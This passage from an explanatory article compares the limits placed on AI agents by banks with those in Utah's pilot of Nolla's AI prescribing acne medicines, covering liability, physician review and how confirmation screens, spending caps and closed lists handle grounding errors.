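Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Neither article includes results from patients in the pilot.

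John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts it can meet the standard expected of physicians. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, counters that the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. The licensing board was more involved this time. Nolla met with it before receiving approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

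Utah also assigns responsibility differently from the banks. Companies in its pilots must carry insurance for AI-related harm or cover it themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms. A licensed physician's name appears on each prescription. The state says the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, but the Doctronic agreement suspends some disciplinary rules for a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The physician's name therefore offers patients less protection than it seems to, though they can still sue.

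### Which limits catch a grounding error

The banks and Utah limit what an agent can do in several ways. Some can reveal that a decision lacks support, while others only reduce the damage from such a decision.

| Device | Example | Effect on a grounding error | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Google's and Anthropic's finance tools | Does not stop wrong advice | Stops the agent from moving money |
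| Confirmation | Bank of America's plan for money leaving an account | Catches it if the person checks the facts | Stops a payment the person recognises as unwanted |
| Spending cap | Robinhood's accounts for agents | Limits the cost | Limits the cost |
| Closed list | Nolla's eight medicines | Rules out unlisted treatments, but not a wrong choice from the list | Stops any unlisted action |
| Staged review | Physicians' checks in Utah | Catches it if the reviewer has the right evidence | Can reveal it too |

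Robinhood, a brokerage, keeps the money an agent can use separate from the customer's other funds, sets limits and includes a switch to stop the agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer bears the risk. A purchase within the limit can go through even if the agent misreads an old price and buys the wrong shares.

Confirmation works best for facts the customer already knows. Someone who asked to pay $80 will probably notice if the confirmation screen shows $800. Confirmation protects the customer much less when the agent has left out or misdescribed a rule, as with the keyboard exchange in tau-bench, unless the screen shows that rule beside the button.

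Limiting an AI to a closed list can make a grounding error less serious, though it doesn't detect the error. The wrong cream from Nolla's list may leave a patient with dry skin, but an unsuitable drug from a longer list could do much more harm. Utah's AI office demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. By that standard, prescribing an acne cream is a better first test than making a wire transfer, even if the AI is equally accurate at both.

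Only staged review compares the agent's decision with the evidence for it. But a physician who sees the same photograph and questionnaire as the AI may miss the same fact, and their agreement would count as a success. In the lisinopril case, a blood-pressure reading would help more than a second opinion on the patient's answers.
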